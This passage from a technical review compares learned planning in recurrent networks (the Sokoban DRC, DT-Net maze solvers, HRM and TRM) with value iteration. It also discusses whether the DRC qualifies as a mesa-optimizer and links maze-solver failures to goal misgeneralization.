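For the DRC's "box right" channel, which can be written P(right, s), the mechanisms above amount very roughly to

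new P(right, s) = f[ b · P(right, s₊) + c · P(right, s₋) + turns − w · (other directions at s) + map(s) ]

Here b, c and w are positive weights, and f keeps the result within fixed limits. "Turns" stands for the weaker contributions from paths that change direction, and map(s) stands for the signals from boxes, targets and walls. This sketch leaves out the gates, the three layers and the long-term channels.

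The term b · P(right, s₊) resembles a backup. If the plan pushes a box right from the next square, it becomes more likely to push the box right from this one, just as a high Q-value at the next cell raises the Q-value at this one. We can learn little about what training found from the map-like layout and the shared local weights, because the DRC's designers chose both, but the rest of the sketch is more informative.

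The term c · P(right, s₋) has no counterpart in value iteration. It extends a path forward from a box, whereas value spreads only from the reward. In a maze with no target, value iteration would have no value to spread, but the DRC's kernels would still start paths at the boxes.

The two algorithms also choose between directions differently. When value iteration takes a maximum, the losing Q-values remain in their channels, and one of them can become the maximum in the next sweep if the values around it change. In the DRC, the winning direction suppresses the others. A suppressed direction can return only if the winning direction weakens, as happened when the failed branch hit a wall.

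The network also differs from value iteration in what it stores. Value iteration gives every reachable cell a value, whereas a path channel shows only where the current plan runs. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of exploring in every direction, at least when the box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. In earlier work, they trained a probe to find the value of each plan, and it failed. This failure is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what they later found in the weights.

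The DRC and value iteration differ most in how they handle walls. In a VIN, a wall's penalty lowers the value of moves into it, and the maximum then discards those moves, so the penalty normally spreads no further. Value iteration spreads value along all routes at once, so it does not need to retreat from dead ends. The DRC follows some routes before others and has to retreat when they fail. In the 20×20 level, the failed branch had started at the target, so the negative signal travelled back towards the target. In value iteration, a lowered value spreads away from the goal, as in the corridor example.

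| Part | Value iteration in a VIN | Trained Sokoban DRC | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the state | Follows the map | Follows the map | Yes, by design |
| Update | Local kernels shared by all cells | Local kernels shared by all squares | Yes, by design |
| Where spreading starts | Goal | Targets, boxes and agent | Partly |
| Choice of direction | Maximum, losing scores remain | Mutual inhibition, losing directions fade | Partly |
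| Stored quantity | Future reward from every cell | Planned moves along particular paths | No |
| Effect of walls | Penalty that the maximum ignores | Negative signal that travels back and prunes the path | No |
| Reading out a move | Q-values at the agent's cell | Next-move channels active at the agent's square | Largely |

The last row is the most interesting match. The VIN has a built-in step that picks out the agent's cell, and the DRC learned a step with a similar effect.

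### When the longer path wins

Agents trained with a penalty for every step should prefer short routes, and the DRC usually finds them. Value iteration would favor shorter routes by giving them higher values. To test whether the DRC does the same, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level where a box could reach its target by a path of 7 squares or one of 13. Before the network started, they wrote all but the last two squares of each path into its memory. The network completed both paths, kept the 13-square one and deleted the 7-square one.

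With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the target, value iteration would score the longer path at 0.9^12, or about 0.28, and the shorter one at 0.9^6, or about 0.53. The training penalty of 0.1 per step would also favour the shorter path, by 0.6 points for the six extra pushes alone. Planting the paths in memory would have affected value iteration only temporarily, since it converges to the correct values from any starting point.

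The researchers then changed the starting state so that the longer path lacked three squares and the shorter one still lacked two. This time the network chose the shorter path. They concluded that the network chooses whichever path connects first, and that this is normally the shorter one because it takes less time to build.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that every path grows by one square per round from each end.

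| Starting state | 7-square path connects | 13-square path connects | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing drawn yet | Round 4 | Round 7 | Usually the shorter |
| Two squares missing from each | Round 1 | Round 1 | The longer |
| Two missing from the shorter, three from the longer | Round 1 | Round 2 | The shorter |

In the first row, the shorter path connects three rounds earlier and can suppress the longer one before the longer one is complete, so no part of the network has to measure or compare their lengths. In the second row, planting the paths removes this lead. Both connect at the same time, and the outcome depends on activation strength, which happened to be higher for the longer path because of how the straight-extension kernels had built it up.

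Timing can also produce preferences that path length alone would not. Turning kernels are weaker than straight ones, so a path with many bends should develop more slowly than a straight path of the same length. A preference for fewer turns may be useful in Sokoban, where the agent has to walk around a box before pushing it in a new direction.

The experiment used only one hand-made level and a starting state that would not occur in normal play. The second condition is also less informative than the first, because the winning path was shorter and closer to completion. Leaving three squares missing from the shorter path and two from the longer one would have separated the two explanations better.

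The result does not exclude every form of value iteration. With no discount and no cost per move, both paths would have a value of 1, and a small difference in strength could decide between them. But that version is equivalent to a reachability flood, so any preference for short paths would have to come from the order in which the wave reaches cells. The DRC is closer to a scheme where each cell stores the direction of the first wave to reach it and ignores later ones, except that the DRC sends waves from both ends and can withdraw them.

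### Plans that fade on large boards

The DRC's plans weaken as they get longer. To run the network on boards larger than 10×10, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final layer, which accepts only one board size, with a small probe that predicts the next move. In their earlier work, they tested the network on zig-zag levels, which have an obvious but long route. It solved these up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 onwards, however much thinking time it had. It solved the level with the dead end at 20×20 but failed at 30×30.

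Activations in the path channels shrank each time the network extended a path, so on a 40×40 board the path could not get further than 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained on small boards, where stronger weights would have helped little. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, paths extended further, and the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25.

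They also solved the dead-end level at 40×40 this way, though the main text of their paper gives the factor as 1.4 and an appendix gives it as 1.2. The same appendix shows the network stuck in a loop on a 40×40 board with a factor of 1.4. It could not back out of a wrong path, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The fix therefore works but is fragile, and it still fails on very large boards.

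The effect of scaling the weights suggests that the DRC's fading activations differ from discounting, although a probe alone might not distinguish the two. If the value weights of a VIN contain a discount of 0.9, multiplying them by 1.2 raises it to 1.08. Rewards would then be worth more the further away they were, and the values would grow without limit. The DRC tolerates the same change because its activations are bounded and its choice of path does not depend on an accurate measure of distance.

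Fading is not inevitable in this architecture either. In *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush describes a DRC trained on mazes from 5×5 to 25×25 that, given enough time, formed plans in mazes as large as 199×199. Bush presents these as preliminary examples and gives no success rates, but they show that a DRC can learn to extend a path much further than the Sokoban agent does.

### Does the network have a value function?

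The first version of the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues had "value function" in its title. They argued that activation strength in the path channels acts as a value function, because it determines which of two competing paths survives and because negative strength spreads along a path that has failed. The final version has a different title, and its abstract mentions a "planning-like algorithm", path channels and part of a transition model, but not a value function. The body of the revised paper still uses the term, with more qualification, and the team's conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the phrase "sort of a value function".

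The evidence better supports the more cautious wording. The strength of a path channel reflects how committed the network is to a move, not how much reward will follow. The first version acknowledged that this strength does not capture the length of the plan. In the test with two planted paths, the stronger path would have earned less reward.

The analogy still partly holds. Negative signals at walls evaluate a path in one respect, since they mark it as impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the network's critic counts the active squares in the path channels, which would let it estimate the number of steps left. If so, the network computes its value estimate from a plan it has already chosen, whereas value iteration computes values first and derives the plan from them.

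"Transition model" is a fairer description of the extension kernels. They encode that a box pushed right moves one square right, and the stopping signals encode where it cannot go. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* says the kernels represent "part of" such a model, because they cover the movement of a single box rather than the complete state of the puzzle.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues also make the larger claim that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer. They had already called it one in *Pacing Outside the Box*, based on its behaviour. A reader objected in a comment that the extra thinking time might just allow more elaborate processing of the picture, as in a deeper network, and that Hubinger and colleagues require a mesa-optimizer to search internally. *Interpreting learned search* answers that this search has now been found, and the revised paper and the slides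 repeat the claim.

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it runs a search and has an internal objective that scores the results. The evidence that the DRC searches has become much stronger. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues still thought, with low confidence, that it did not, because they had found no competing plans held in its memory at the same time and no mechanism for choosing between them. Their later work found both. The network develops alternative paths at the same time, drops those that fail and revives others.

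However, the alternatives are paths for individual boxes, not complete solutions. Much of the difficulty of Sokoban is deciding which box to move first. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues say they cannot explain how it decides when to switch. They found that the network searches for routes, but it is still unknown whether it also searches through the possible orders of pushes.

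It is harder to establish that the network has an internal objective. If the objective is whatever makes a path's activation strong, then any network with competing signals has one. An image classifier whose "cat" signal suppresses its "dog" signal also keeps the stronger option, but nobody would say that it pursues a goal. An objective should be a standard that the network applies to its candidate plans and that an investigator could find separately from the choice.

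The best candidate for such a standard is the set of channels that mark the targets, together with the kernels that start paths there. Like the reward image in a VIN, these determine where plans should end. One could test this by writing a false target into the channels and checking whether the agent plans to push a box onto it. If it does, that would show that the network contains an editable goal, but not that it ranks plans by how well they achieve the goal. The test with two planted paths suggests that it does not rank them by cost.

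The slides use a looser definition, in which a mesa-optimizer is an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. The DRC is a reasonable example by that definition but only a partial one by the stricter definition, because there is good evidence that it searches and little evidence that it has an explicit objective. This matters in practice because a researcher who assumed that the DRC's path strengths were values might conclude that its objective favors long routes, when it has no measure of length.

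### One architecture and one game

The detailed account of the weights covers DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban, and is incomplete even for those. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, some of which seem to matter on difficult levels. They also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network switch to a different plan, and they cannot explain why.

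The DRC's architecture probably encouraged it to learn this solution. Bush argues that because a ConvLSTM's memory is a grid, it can naturally store facts about each square at the matching position and so serve as an implicit model of the board. But networks can form plans of this kind without a ConvLSTM. In a 24-layer ResNet trained on Sokoban, probes for box pushes became more accurate until about the tenth layer, and probes for the agent's moves until about the sixteenth. The ResNet seems to plan for the boxes first and then work out the agent's route. No comparable analysis of its weights shows whether it extends and prunes paths as the DRC does.

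The planning algorithm a network learns may depend more on the game than on the network's architecture. Bush also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food scattered over a maze and avoids ghosts. Preliminary probes suggested that this agent also plans, but only by searching forward to varying depths. Mini PacMan has no single square where a plan must end, so the agent has no obvious place from which to plan backward.

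## Recurrent maze solvers trained on finished solutions

The Sokoban agents learned from rewards for their moves. Other researchers have trained recurrent networks on pictures of mazes paired with pictures of the solved routes, so these networks output a picture of the route instead of choosing moves. They have no planning module, but like a VIN they apply the same layers repeatedly, so they could in principle learn value iteration. The network that researchers have examined most closely seems to eliminate dead ends instead.

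### Deep thinking networks

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, asked whether a network trained on small mazes could solve larger ones by running for longer. The input image has black walls, a red start and a green goal. The target output is white along the route and black elsewhere, and a maze counts as solved only if the whole output is correct. Maze sizes include the squares between cells, which are either walls or openings, so a 9×9 maze has only 5×5 cells.

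The network's encoder turns the image into a grid of features. A recurrent block of four convolution layers then updates the grid many times with the same weights. Three final layers classify each pixel as on or off the route. Because every layer is a convolution, the network accepts mazes of any size.

Networks trained with 20 iterations on 9×9 mazes solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and with five more iterations they solved over 70%. But extra iterations could make a correct answer wrong. In one published example, the output was correct for two iterations before a few pixels flipped.

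*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* calls this overthinking and prevents it with two changes. The first, recall, gives the recurrent block the maze again in every iteration, much as a VIN gets its reward image:

new features = r(old features, maze)

Without recall, the network has to keep the walls in its memory, where errors can build up.

The second change is progressive training:

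1. Run the network for a random number of iterations, n, without computing gradients.
2. Run it for another random number, k, with n + k at most 30.
3. Compare the output with the correct route and compute gradients through the last k iterations only.

Under the progressive loss, the network cannot rely on the number of earlier iterations, so it has to learn a step that improves any partial solution. A Bellman backup has the same property. For mazes, the progressive loss has a weight of 1%, and the other 99% is on the loss from ordinary 30-iteration runs.

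After training only on 9×9 mazes, networks with both recall and progressive training solved an average of 97% of 59×59 mazes. Networks with recall but no progressive training solved 83%, and networks without recall failed. On 201×201 mazes the success rate was 74%, and the solutions for 20 of the 100 test mazes had only one wrong pixel. The paper also shows a solved 801×801 maze, which took 20,000 iterations.

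These mazes are easier than their size suggests. Schwarzschild and colleagues generated them by depth-first search, which leaves no loops. Exactly one route joins any two cells, so a network never has to compare route lengths.

### Mazes that break the networks

Knutson and colleagues tested two trained networks on mazes that differed from the training set in more than size. The first, DT-Net, was the best maze solver from *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. The second, PI-Net, came from *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022). PI-Net's training encourages path independence, meaning that the network reaches the same long-run behaviour whatever the initial state of its memory.

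With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but got worse beyond 59×59.

Two other changes reduced accuracy far more. In the training mazes, the start always had only one exit. When the start could have several exits, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's fell to 94%. The more exits the start had, the more often the networks failed. Knutson and colleagues also created loops by opening walls at random. Accuracy then dropped steeply for both networks, and running DT-Net beyond 30 iterations did not help.

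### Filling dead ends

An Alignment Forum post, *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, offers an explanation. It describes work from 2023 at the research organisation FAR AI, whose author trained the same kind of network on 9×9 mazes and plotted its output over 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze. The plots suggested roughly this procedure:

1. Mark the start and goal as positive and every dead end as negative.
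2. Spread these marks along the corridors.
3. At a junction, wait until marks have arrived from all the corridors but one.
4. If all of them are negative, continue with a negative mark. If one is positive, continue with a positive mark.

The negative marks carry out dead-end filling, which needs no distances or values and always works in a maze without loops.

The following maze has a loop. The agent can move up, down, left and right.

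| Start | A | B | C | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | **D** | wall | **E** | wall |
| **F** | **H** | **I** | **J** | wall |

Dead-end filling closes F, whose only open neighbour is H. It then stops because H still has two open neighbours, D and I, and every other cell on the loop has at least two. The output therefore shows both the four-move route along the top and the eight-move route around the bottom. If a wall replaced I, it would break the loop, and dead-end filling would close F, H and D on one side and J and E on the other, leaving only the correct route.

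Value iteration handles the loop without difficulty. With a reward of 1 for entering the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, the values settle as follows:

| 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | 0.729 | wall | 0.9 | wall |
| 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | wall |

At A, moving right leads to a cell worth 0.9 and moving down leads to one worth 0.729, so the agent takes the short route. Taking the maximum rules out the longer route without first having to close any cells.

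DT-Net agreed with a dead-end-filling program 98.8% of the time on mazes with and without loops. This agreement is informative because both wrongly leave loops in their answers. Every correct method draws the same route through a loop-free maze, but few methods would make the same mistakes on mazes with loops. PI-Net's outputs often looked similar but had pieces missing, so it rarely matched the program exactly.

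The match is still imperfect, because true dead-end filling does not depend on how many exits the start has. The positive marks may explain the difference, though nobody appears to have tested this. If the start has one exit, a positive mark spreading from it can only follow the route, but with two exits it can also spread into a side branch. Knutson and colleagues mention no similar restriction on the goal in the training mazes, so the network may have learned to clean up side branches at the goal but never at the start.

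A second mismatch comes from *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026), which examined a released network of the same design. The network's answer for a pixel last changed after 6.2 iterations on average in 9×9 mazes and after 19.7 in 33×33 mazes. The network normally solved all 32 of the 9×9 test mazes, but it solved none when the experimenters froze each pixel once its answer had stopped changing. Freezing would not affect a dead-end-filling program, since a closed square never has to change again. Updates to the network's memory at a pixel must therefore remain useful after the visible answer there is final.

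Knutson and colleagues relate DT-Net's failures to goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. DT-Net removes dead ends very reliably, which in its training mazes was the same as finding the route. The Alignment Forum post says the procedure is technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points, but is too limited to reveal much about more capable optimizers. The project then moved on to the Sokoban agents.

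### Fixed points and cycles

Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net usually ends up alternating between two points. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* had suggested that its networks converge to a fixed point, because their features changed less and less from one iteration to the next.

On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net's state settled at a single point in 15 of 100 cases. On mazes from 19×19 to 59×59, it never did, and instead alternated between two points or, in a few cases, two loops. PI-Net's state settled at a single point every time.

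Settling made no visible difference to accuracy. DT-Net solved all its large mazes while alternating, and PI-Net failed on some of its large mazes after settling. This is compatible with Anil and colleagues' finding that path independence correlates with better results on harder problems, since a network can be path independent if it always ends in the same cycle. The alternation might also explain the freezing result, because a frozen pixel would be stuck in one of its two states while its neighbours kept switching.

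### A wavefront written by hand

These networks could have represented a more general algorithm. Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) wrote the weights for one by hand in *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*. A neural cellular automaton is a single convolution layer applied repeatedly to a grid, and theirs finds shortest paths in two stages.

In the first stage, one wave spreads from the start and another from the goal, and a counter at each open square tracks the iterations since a wave reached it. The second stage begins where the waves meet. That square joins the path, then any neighbour that a wave reached exactly one iteration earlier, and this repeats until the path reaches the start and the goal. In the maze with the loop, the waves first meet at B after two iterations. The path then grows to A and C, then to the start and goal.

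This is breadth-first search from both ends, and it stores times instead of discounted values. A wave alone does not produce a picture of the route, so the network has to trace the route back afterwards. Value iteration would need a similar second stage.

Earle and colleagues also trained automata of this kind from scratch on 16×16 mazes. The best small version, with 22,464 weights, averaged 88.8% accuracy on 32×32 mazes. In the example they show, the trained network first activated every open square, then strengthened the squares between start and goal while the others faded. That looks more like pruning than the handwritten waves, although it is only one example.

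### Recurrent reasoning models on Maze-Hard

Since 2025, much of the work on recurrent maze solvers has used Maze-Hard, a set of 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 squares. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes the two best-known designs. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) runs a fast module for several steps before each update of a slow module, which produces the answer. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one small network in place of the two modules. The network refines a working state several times, then uses it to update an answer state.

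On mazes, TRM uses attention, which lets information pass between any two squares in a single step. In a convolutional network, information can travel only a limited distance per step. Training compares TRM's answer with the correct route after each of up to 16 rounds of computation, called segments.

| Model | Test set | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| TRM, as first published | Maze-Hard | 85.3% |
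| TRM, retrained with consistent labels | Maze-Hard | 94.5% |
| STRM, a version with a single state | Maze-Hard | 94.2% |
| Message-passing network | Maze-Unique | 99.9% |

The first three rows come from Glass and colleagues, and the two retrained scores are for the best checkpoints. The improvement from 85.3% to 94.5% came largely from consistent training labels and has little to do with planning. Most Maze-Hard mazes have several equally short routes, but only the one chosen by the labeling program's tie-breaking rule counts as correct. Researchers often add rotated and mirrored copies of mazes to the training set, but a mirrored route can violate that rule. Training with such copies lowered TRM's score from 84.6% to 11.7%. The score reached 94.5% once Glass and colleagues recomputed the routes by the original rule.

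A Maze-Hard score thus partly measures how well a network reproduces one program's choice between equally short routes. A perfect planner that chose differently would fail many mazes, so these scores are not comparable with the success rates of VINs. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) introduced Maze-Unique, where each maze has only one shortest route. Models trained on it improved when they ran for longer, while models trained on the original mazes stayed the same or got slightly worse.

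Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, trained the message-passing network in the table. It has only 32,000 parameters and connects each open square to its open neighbours, so like a GVIN it receives the possible moves as input. A similar network trained by ordinary backpropagation through all its steps solved 5.8% of the mazes, so success depended heavily on the training procedure. After training on 30×30 mazes, their network solved 81% of mazes at 90×90 and 47% at 120×120. He and Wu (2026), in *The Lagrangian Brain*, report that a model that learns local rules without gradients found shortest paths in mazes with 64 times the training area. They describe its planning as a wave from the goal that meets a wave from the present state, much like the handwritten rule.

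### What HRM and TRM compute at each step

HRM and TRM both find much of the route early. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that when HRM solves a Maze-Hard maze, it nearly always does so within the first few segments. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) decoded both models' answers after the first segment and found that they already contained much of the final route. The hidden states also changed most sharply at the beginning.

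One segment of HRM contains only six calls to its modules, while a route between opposite corners of a 30×30 maze takes at least 58 moves. If each call carried values only one square further, most of such a route could not appear within one segment. HRM therefore cannot be running one sweep of single moves per call, though it may still use some form of value iteration with longer jumps.

Miyanishi and Morimura also disturbed the state at one square of the route and measured where the effects appeared. In TRM's answer state, 58% of the change stayed within one square along the route, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. By the next cycle the share was 3.9%, so the disturbance had spread almost evenly over the route. In value iteration with small kernels, the disturbance would have moved outwards by one square per sweep. The experiment shows how far information travels, but not whether that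 information consists of values, distances or pieces of a route.

### Target, mazes or architecture?

DT-Net and the Sokoban DRC are both convolutional networks that repeat their layers, but DT-Net closes dead ends while the DRC extends paths from boxes and targets. They also differ in training signal, puzzles and design details, so comparing them directly cannot show which of these differences explain why their methods differ.

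The evidence is strongest for the influence of the training mazes, because Knutson and colleagues changed them while keeping the rest of DT-Net's training the same. Opening just 1% of the walls in these mazes sharply raised the network's accuracy across all the test mazes. The openings create loops, so the network can no longer succeed by filling dead ends alone, as it could in loop-free mazes. But the retrained networks did less well on larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could not match their outputs to any known algorithm, so removing the dead-end shortcut did not lead to a clean version of value iteration.

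Dead-end filling does not provide the same shortcut in Sokoban. Each square in a two-by-two block of open floor has at least two open neighbours, so filling dead ends would leave the whole block open. The Sokoban agents would probably have needed another method whatever their training signal.

The training target probably matters too. The network is trained to output an image of the route, and each dead end it fills makes that image more accurate by removing wrong squares. Spreading values through the maze would not improve the image until the network had traced the route. Progressive training strengthens the incentive to fill dead ends, because it rewards a good answer after any number of iterations.

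Other training targets require different information. *Neural network design for J function approximation in dynamic programming* describes a network trained to output the value of every open square in a maze, and Ilin and colleagues later did the same with distances. Dead-end filling cannot produce these values or distances. In *Continuous Memory Machines*, Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent model to list the moves through 39×39 mazes. It solved 61.6% of them on average, with large differences between runs. Its attention moved along the route, as one might expect when a network has to list moves in order.

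All of these comparisons change something besides the training target. A cleaner experiment would train the same network on the same mazes, some of them with loops, to output either the route, the value of every square or only the next move. The answer may not be simple, because in Sokoban a DRC stores whole paths even though it has to produce only one move at a time, for which values would be enough.

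The role of architecture is less clear. Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net and a simpler network that always converges performed about equally well when trained on the same varied mazes. They concluded that data variety mattered more than the choice of model. Attention makes a bigger difference because, with it, HRM and TRM don't have to spread information step by step.

DT-Net and the DRC also both prune dead ends, which value iteration does not do. DT-Net seems to prune every dead-end corridor in the maze, whereas the DRC prunes only paths it has already started to plan.
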